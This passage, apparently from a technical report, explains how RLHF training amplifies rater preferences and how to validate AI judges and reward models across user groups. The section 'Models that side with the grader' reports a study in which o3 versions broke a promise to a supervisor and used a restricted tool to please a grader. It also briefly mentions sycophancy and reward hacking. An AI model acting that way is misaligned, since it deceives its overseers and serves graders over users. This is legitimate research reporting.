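The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's responses. Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The number β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives a result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves in a few lines:

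π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Now compare a formal style with a plain one. If their answers are equally good in other respects, the formula reduces to:

trained odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap/β)

Suppose the formal style scores 0.2 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters prefer it 55% of the time. If the starting model uses both styles equally and β is 0.1, the odds that the trained model writes formally are exp(2), or 7.39 to 1, which means it does so 88% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on β and on the starting model.

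| β | Formal answers, starting from 50% | Formal answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the trained model can misrepresent the raters' preferences even if the reward model describes them perfectly. When raters are split between two answers, the trained model reproduces that split if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1. With no penalty, the best-scoring model always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority is only 51%.

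The same thing can happen between user groups. Suppose three quarters of the raters prefer formal answers 60 to 40, and the rest prefer plain ones by the same margin. Together they prefer formal answers 55 to 45. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the chatbot then gives everyone formal answers 88% of the time, so the smaller group gets its preferred style in 12% of answers. No rater made a mistake, and the reward model predicted the pooled votes correctly.

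Repeated training compounds the effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training k times against the same reward, each time starting from the last result, has the same optimum as training once with β divided by k. At β = 0.1, a second round would raise the share of formal answers from 88% to 98%. In the paper's experiments, however, repeated training gave better results by the true measure of quality than lowering β did.

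### What the formula assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the model can represent it, and that the two styles have the same spread of other qualities. Real training falls short of the optimum. Developers may stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues expect to reduce the distortion but not remove it. The 88% figure is therefore a limit under these assumptions, not a forecast.

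Equal starting odds are also a simplifying assumption. When Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model usually strongly favored one answer, perhaps because longer answers are much less probable. Equal odds are more plausible for broad styles than for individual answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the optimum isn't necessarily more one-sided than people's preferences, because it depends on the reward, the starting model and the people. In the table, a model that starts with 10% formal answers ends at 45% when β is 0.1, which is still below the raters' 55%.

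Best-of-N sampling enlarges the preference much less. If scores within each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 answers raises the share of formal answers from 50% to only about 59%.

Experiments support the direction of the effect better than its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. For each question with a mistaken suggestion from the user, they scored 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses averaged higher scores on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The same mechanism would act on a bias against a user group, although that is a different kind of bias.

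Reward models can also exaggerate a preference before this kind of training begins. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons in tests that isolated particular biases. The rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

Developers can reduce the enlargement by changing the training goal. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that rewards variety, which brought the trained models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences in two experiments. This preserves a minority's share of the answers, but it doesn't ensure that those answers reach the readers who prefer them.

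### Models that side with the grader

In the formula, training raises and lowers the probabilities of responses. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training.

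The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and got a coding task that it couldn't finish without that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the grader in its documents rewarded completion, and 9% when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Swapping the preferences therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 earlier.

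The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test. When the researchers set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, the balance among them changed comparatively little. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

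This evidence comes from coding tasks with an automated code grader, and the o3 versions were not the product OpenAI released. Nobody has run the experiment with a grader that disfavors a dialect. If the finding carries over, a model could avoid the dialect even in situations its training never covered, and even when the user wants it. Tests would also be less informative, since a model that tailors its answers to graders may score well with an AI judge while serving users badly. No clinical instrument has this problem, because an oximeter's readings don't train patients to appear healthy.

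### Which uses the argument covers

The case for validating by group before use is strongest when developers train a chatbot on open-ended answers. All four premises apply there, though the second applies only in its weaker form, and training can enlarge a small bias. Repair is also harder, because a developer who finds a fault in a reward model after training has to correct the chatbot as well, whereas a hospital can throw away a bad oximeter.

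Using an AI judge to grade students' essays is the closest match to medicine. A biased judge immediately affects a particular person, as a wrong oximeter reading does, and the school may never learn of it. Training does not amplify the bias in this case, but the harm to one student is reason enough to test the judge before using it.

For benchmarks and data filtering, the premises hold but the timing is less urgent. Developers who keep the original texts can score them again with a better grader, so they only need the group results before they publish a comparison or train on the filtered data. The argument is weakest for calculations and code that a program checks, because the right answer is the same for every group. Somebody still has to check the answer key, as MedCalc-Bench shows.

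A grader that fails for one group may still be better than the alternative. In three of the five datasets that Alipour and colleagues examined, the language models agreed with the consensus of human raters more closely than individual raters did. A school that replaces a biased AI judge with a single teacher could therefore make its grading less fair. The relevant comparison is between the AI judge and the grader that would replace it, tested on the same groups.

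## How to validate a reward model or judge across user groups

The clinical instruments that failed suggest how to test a grader on different user groups. Suppose a company runs a health chatbot in Kenya, where people write to it in English, Swahili or a mixture of the two. The company wants an AI judge to pass or fail the chatbot's answers. Most of the steps would be the same for a reward model.

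### State who the judge is for

The company should publish the intended users and the reference population next to the judge's scores, so that the reference population doesn't become a hidden default, as light-skinned volunteers did for the oximeter. For a reward model, that means listing the labelers' countries, languages and instructions, the share of labels that came from other models, and the base model. For an AI judge, the company can name the model, its version, its prompt and the people whose ratings served as the criterion. A note such as "checked against 600 ratings by Nairobi nurses, all in English" takes almost no effort to write, and Swahili speakers can see from it that nobody has tested the judge in their language.

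The statement should also name the decision the judge will make. Crayton (2026) argues in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* that a scorer is valid only for a particular outcome, comparison, population and sampling method. A judge that reliably picks the better of two answers may still be far too strict when it passes or fails single answers, as some of the judges Lyu and Thompson tested were.

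### Choose groups by how the judge could fail

The hospital records that exposed the oximeter's bias listed patients' race, a poor stand-in for the skin tone that caused the error. The EXAKT researchers therefore measured skin tone directly. An AI judge works only from text, so the company should start with features of the text that could change a verdict without changing the quality of the answer, such as its language, spelling mistakes or cautious wording. It should then add traits of the reader that change what a good answer is. For example, a reader with little schooling needs plainer wording, and a pregnant reader needs different advice about painkillers.

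The test should also compare a few broad groups, such as those defined by race, religion or disability. These characteristics can affect how people write and what they want from an answer, and discrimination law may apply whatever the cause of a gap between groups. Broad comparisons can also catch failures that developers didn't foresee. An oximeter maker that knew nothing about how melanin affects LED light could still have found the device's bias by routinely comparing readings in light and dark skin.

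### Check facts against answers and taste against people

The health care score looked unbiased because evaluators checked it against cost, which it had been built to predict and which was easy to get from insurance claims. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators who automate grading may similarly drift toward measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

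For the health chatbot, the company needs a pharmacist's list of correct doses, a test of whether readers understand the answers, and Swahili speakers to rate the tone of the Swahili answers. The raters should not see the judge's verdicts. At least two of them should rate some of the same answers, to show how much they disagree with each other. A second language model is a poor substitute for these raters because it may share the judge's errors.

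*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) surveys 24 recent papers and finds that they rarely state choices that affect the reported agreement between judges and people, such as how they counted ties or unreadable verdicts. For yes-or-no criteria, five popular measures, including Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, give the same number, so reporting several of them provides no more evidence than reporting one.

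### How many answers from each group

In 2013, the FDA recommended testing oximeters on a group that included too few dark-skinned volunteers to reveal a modest bias. The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the gap between the two groups being compared. The table is for a company that wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Judge's accuracy in the two groups | Answers needed per group |
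|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 70% and 80% | about 290 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,090 |

Crayton gives a similar figure, 292, for a ten-point difference. To compare the judge's sensitivity in English and Swahili, the company needs 290 acceptable answers in each language. If 70% of answers are acceptable, raters must rate about 415 per language to find that many. To compare specificity, the company needs 290 unacceptable answers in each language, which means rating about 970 per language.

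Sampling all users at random is an inefficient way to reach these numbers. If 2% of users write in Swahili, the company would need 14,500 answers to get 290 in Swahili. It should instead sample each language separately, as EXAKT did when it over-represented patients with darker skin, and give the Swahili answers less weight when calculating overall accuracy. If Swahili raters are scarce, it can also rate many more English answers. Once it knows the English accuracy almost exactly, about 140 Swahili answers are enough to detect a drop from 80% to 70%.

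Evaluators should choose answers at random within each language. They like to collect difficult cases to find faults, but they can't use those cases to measure how common the faults are. In Crayton's study, the same automatic scorer got 0.67 out of 1 on a sample full of hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends estimating a judge's error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the data to be graded, because a sample chosen for convenience can give the wrong rates.

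Groups also overlap, and some combinations will contain hardly anyone. Four languages, four levels of education and three age bands, for example, make 48 combinations. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 48 cells, which were types of task record rather than groups of people. They required at least five acceptable and five unacceptable labeled examples in a cell before estimating the judge's error rates there. With 600 labels, the qualifying cells covered only 21% of the cases to be graded, and even with 4,800 labels they covered 80%.

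A company could test languages and education levels separately, then examine only the combinations where it has reason to expect problems, such as Swahili speakers with little schooling. It should choose the main comparisons in advance, because with 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Another option is a mixed model, which estimates all the groups together and pulls the figures for small groups toward the average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that such models often give more precise estimates of uncertainty for benchmark scores, though NIST did not apply them to user groups. This pull toward the average can hide a small group for which the judge is much worse, so the company should publish the raw counts too. For very small groups, no method helps much. *How to Run Statistics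 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, and even with 15, a measured rate of 70% could be off by 23 points in either direction.

### Test pairs that differ only in wording

Researchers can change one feature of a text and hold the rest constant. The company could have fluent speakers rewrite 300 English answers in Swahili without changing the advice, then ask other speakers to confirm that the content matches. If the judge passes fewer of the Swahili versions, the wording is the cause. Comparisons of average lung volumes lacked this control, so they could not separate the effects of childhood exposures from everything else that differed between groups.

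Using the same items for each group also requires far fewer answers. In Yin's test, GPT-4.1 Mini was about 6 points less accurate in Chinese than in English. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 770 items per language if each language had different items. With the same items in both languages, it takes about 290 pairs, because differences in difficulty between items cancel out.

Rewriting can introduce unusual spellings, as it did in the test of African American Language, so the company should include standard-language answers with equally unusual spellings for comparison. The company also needs real Swahili questions, because people who write in Swahili may ask about different foods, clinics and remedies, and a judge can fail on those subjects even if it scores translations fairly.

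### Report errors at the cut-off

Oximeter makers reported an average measure of accuracy that hardly changed even when the device missed many more emergencies in patients with dark skin. For the health chatbot, the equivalents of missed emergencies are the share of acceptable answers the judge fails and the share of unacceptable answers it passes, measured in each language at the pass mark the company will use.

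Some statistics that look relevant don't measure how accurate a judge is. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer should contain. Zhu had built the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so it reflected the set of answers rather than Claude's accuracy. The error rates were much more useful because they showed that Claude credited 10.4% of the missing points but overlooked only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those lines.

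A pooled score can hide large differences in error rates. Crayton studied six language models that answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Some prompts were neutral, and others pressed the model to accept that the thing existed. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims. On 288 answers, its F1 score was 0.916 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of unsupported claims that the scorer caught. But the scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% to 33.3% of sound answers, depending on which of the six kinds of prompt was used.

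These were prompt conditions, not user groups, and the lowest and highest rates come from 1 answer in 38 and 7 in 21. The differences between conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.105). The reference labels also came from a language model. Even so, F1 doesn't count sound answers that the scorer correctly did not flag, so it can stay high even when false alarms are common in one condition.

A larger test on 300 identical cases gave firmer evidence that such errors distort comparisons. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and that smaller increase could have been zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under the scorer and the reference labels.

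A judge distorts the gap between two groups even when its error rates are the same in both. The judge in the earlier separation example was equally accurate in English and Swahili, but its verdicts showed a gap of 21 points between the languages instead of the true 30.

### Correct the pass rates with each group's own figures

The company can correct the judge's pass rates with the same formula as before, which Lee and colleagues took from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on medical screening tests:

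true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose that 70% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable in each language. The judge has a specificity of 0.80 in both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in English and only 0.80 in Swahili. It therefore passes 72.5% of English answers (0.70 × 0.95 correctly plus 0.30 × 0.20 wrongly) and 62% of Swahili answers (0.70 × 0.80 correctly plus 0.30 × 0.20 wrongly).

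| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 70% | 70% |
| Passed by the judge | 72.5% | 62% |
| Corrected with the English error rates | 70% | 56% |
| Corrected with each language's own error rates | 70% | 70% |

If the company measured the judge's errors only in English, correcting the figures with those error rates would widen a false gap from 10.5 points to 14. Using each language's own error rates removes the gap.

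Ameur and colleagues derive the error that borrowed rates cause. If p is the true rate, it is:

[p × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (borrowed specificity − own specificity)] / (borrowed sensitivity + borrowed specificity − 1)

For Swahili this gives 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.95) / 0.75, or −0.14, which matches the drop from 70% to 56%. They then simulated a ranking of four AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) whose records differed in ways that affected the judge. Correcting with a single set of error rates left the success rates off by up to 24.5 points and the ranking wrong in all 250 runs.

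Their remedy is to have people check a random share of the cases that the judge has graded. Suppose the judge passes 62% of 1,000 Swahili answers. Swahili speakers recheck a random 150 and accept 105, while the judge had passed 93 of the same 150. The difference is 12 answers, or 8 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate rises to 70%. In the simulations, a more refined version of this method kept the largest bias below 0.3 points. The method doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors in every group, because people check cases from the group being measured.

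Lee and colleagues prefer their formula because a simple adjustment of this kind gives wrong results if a company reuses old labels after the chatbot has improved. The two positions are compatible, since the formula suits old labels if the judge's error rates haven't changed, but a fresh random check is safer if the company can run one.

### When a correction helps

Corrected figures are less precise than they look, especially for a group whose answers the judge grades inaccurately. Suppose people rate a random 200 answers in each language, and the judge grades as many as the company likes. Lee and colleagues' approximate formula gives the corrected rate a margin of about 5 points either way in English and 9 in Swahili. If the company ignored the judge and reported the share of the 200 answers that people accepted, the margin would be about 6 points. Using the judge therefore makes the English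 estimate more precise but the Swahili estimate less precise.

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat using the human ratings alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes and found none good enough, though GPT-4.1 Mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Arawjo's rule of thumb for scores on a scale is that a judge is worth using alongside human ratings if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. The judges that Sunkavalli tested on Brazilian essays fall in between, at 0.22 to 0.31. Arawjo also found that running statistical tests on uncorrected scores produces false findings even when the judge and people agree closely. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a small consistent bias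 is easier to detect when there is little random noise.

A correction also can't estimate how common a fault is if the judge never flags it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of customer-service style agents that carry out transactions over several turns. If a judge catches a fifth of the faulty cases, raises no false alarms and flags 10% of all cases, the true fault rate is 50%. If it flags nothing, the true rate can't be calculated from its output, and people have to review the cases themselves.

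Correcting the average also leaves individual verdicts unchanged. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 Swahili answers are acceptable, and the judge rejects 140 of those, compared with 35 in English. The 140 Swahili answers stay rejected even though the corrected average is right. Correction therefore suits benchmarks, where only the average matters, but it doesn't help a student whose essay got the wrong grade or a chatbot in training that loses its reward for a good Swahili answer.

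### Test again when something changes

The bone age atlas's average error changed direction over about fifty years, but an AI judge can change within months. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes and versions on the same responses. Moving from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 judge raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one test but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9% on another. No MiniMax release reliably improved on the one before it, so an upgraded judge still needs to be tested.

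Choi and colleagues consider a judge with a restructured prompt to be a new instrument that needs its own test, even if the underlying model is the same. A company may also have no choice about when to switch judge models. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organization, found when evaluating housing recommendations that a provider could withdraw the judge model and break the test. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance* (2026) recommends having a plan for replacing the model.

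If the company has stored a set of answers with human ratings, it can easily test a new judge on them. It should keep part of that set away from anyone who adjusts the judge's prompt. Otherwise the developers may tune the judge to those particular answers, and it will score better on them than on new ones.

The stored answers used to validate a judge eventually stop resembling the chatbot's real ones. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges of web-browsing agents in which sensitivity was 84–88% for the shortest third of task records and 18–48% for the longest. The analysis doesn't show that length alone caused the drop, but a judge's sensitivity could also fall if its chatbot starts writing much longer answers or serving new users. If the service expands from Nairobi to rural counties, the company needs new questions and ratings from people there.

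### What to do about a gap

The company should disclose a gap as soon as it finds one, because a better judge may take months to build. It can also restrict the judge's use immediately. In the example, the judge could keep grading English answers while nurses grade a sample of the Swahili ones. Nurse grading is slower and more expensive, but doctors who learned about the oximeter's bias had a harder alternative at the bedside, which was to draw arterial blood.

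The right fix depends on the cause. If the judge misreads a few lines of its rubric, the company can rewrite those lines. If a reward model learned from people who barely knew Swahili, votes from fluent speakers should help. If the judge lacks knowledge of Kenyan medicines, a reference answer in the prompt may supply it. Telling the judge to answer as a Kenyan would probably not help, because demographic prompts have worked badly so far.

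Developers can also give a small group's existing votes more weight. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 votes come from Swahili speakers, and they weight these to count as much as the other 900 together. The 1,000 votes then carry only as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, because the result depends heavily on those 100 votes. The lung function norm had the same weakness among the very old. Weighting also fails when groups want opposite things. If one group prefers formal answers 60 to 40 and the other prefers plain ones by the same margin, equal weights give both styles the same score, which matches neither group's preference.

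*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* changes the training itself. Its method, FARO, starts from the usual penalty for mispredicting votes and adds a second penalty when the reward model treats groups too differently:

total penalty = prediction penalty + λ × excess gap between groups

During training, a program raises λ while the gap is above a chosen limit, so the reward model has to close the gap even if it becomes less accurate. Developers can choose what the gap measures. The simplest version is the difference between groups in the average probability that the model gives to the response people chose. Another version makes this comparison among people who share a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age. One form of the method needs people's groups only during training, so users of the finished model don't have to reveal theirs.

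FARO's mathematical guarantee depends on the size of the smallest group. Part of the guarantee's margin shrinks with the square root of that size, so it doubles if the group has a quarter as many votes. Constraining training therefore doesn't remove the need to recruit people.

The experiments used PRISM's votes and three language models with roughly 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. On questions that test whether a model falls back on stereotypes when it lacks information, the simplest version of FARO cut the bias score of Google's Gemma from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell by less than a point. The other two models improved less, from 11.9 to 9.2 and from 11.4 to 9.1. But these comparisons are with the original language models, not with reward models trained on the same votes without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the votes. The tests also cover only stereotypes and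 toxic language, so they don't show whether the scores agree better with each group's own raters.

FARO's simplest constraint can make a good reward model worse. Suppose one group splits 90 to 10 on every pair of answers and another splits 70 to 30. A model that predicts both splits perfectly gives the chosen response an average probability of 0.82 in the first group (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.58 in the second. Under that constraint, the difference of 0.24 would count as unfair. To close it, the model would have to mispredict the split in at least one group. Developers should use such a constraint only after checking that a gap comes from the model's errors and not from a real difference in how much each group's members disagree.

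### One score or several

For matters of fact, a single score is right for everyone if it accounts for circumstances such as pregnancy. A separate standard for the correctness of Swahili answers would treat a disadvantage as normal, as race-specific lung norms may have done. The company may still need a different pass mark for each language to correct for the judge's errors, but it should use a single pass mark once the judge improves.

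For matters of taste, the case for separate scores depends on how much the members of each group agree. In the earlier chatbot example, three quarters of users belong to a group that prefers formal answers 60 to 40, and the rest belong to a group that prefers plain ones by the same margin. If everyone gets formal answers, 55% of users get the style they prefer. Giving each group its majority's style raises that figure only to 60%, because many people in each group disagree with their majority. If the splits were 90 to 10, separate scores would raise the figure from 70% to 90%. Asking each user which style they want could satisfy nearly everyone in both cases, if people answer.

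Separate scores also require more personal data. Testing requires the backgrounds of a few hundred volunteers, who can agree to share them. Scoring by group requires the same information, or a guess, for every user. If a program guesses the group correctly 85% of the time in the 60-to-40 example, the share of satisfied users falls from 60% to 57%, only two points higher than with a single score. Some guesses could also reveal a person's religion or health. Language is easier because it is visible in the question.

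A large developer can afford to test many groups. Twenty groups with 415 answers each and three raters per answer would need 24,900 ratings, or about $50,000 if a rating costs $2. A single school could not pay that, but many schools could share one set of rated essays. Separate reward models for each group would cost much more, because each one needs its own training votes and new tests after every change.

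For most uses, it is best to apply one standard for facts and let each user choose the style. Group scores are useful only where groups clearly differ and users can't easily say what they want. Testing across groups remains essential even when the finished system doesn't use them.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network's guidance of July 2026 covers several of these steps. It recommends defining what is being measured, checking AI judges against human judgments "on a representative sample", and checking the grader for bias and calibration. It also suggests using more than one judge and correcting the results with human labels. But it does not recommend reporting a judge's errors by user group, or specify whom the sample should represent. An evaluator who followed the advice literally and drew 500 answers in proportion to use would have only ten from a group that makes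 up 2% of users.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026, on voluntary draft guidance for automated benchmarks. NFHA and 17 other organizations replied that the draft lacked explicit guidance on civil rights. They asked for stricter standards in areas such as housing, employment and health care, including separate results by race, religion, disability and other legally protected traits.

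That request is about the AI system under test, not directly about its judge. But a biased judge can make a false gap appear between groups or hide a real one. In the Kenyan example, a report of the chatbot's results by language would show Swahili speakers getting worse answers when their answers were equally good. Evaluators need the judge's error rates for each group before they can trust the system's results by group.

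The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, according to the International Network. External validity means that test results hold under real conditions. A judge tested only in English arguably fails this requirement if the product serves Swahili speakers, but this is an interpretation, not an explicit rule about user groups. The FDA's draft guidance for oximeters is much more specific. It sets a minimum number of participants and limits how much performance can differ between skin tones. The International Network's guidance sets no such numbers for AI judges.
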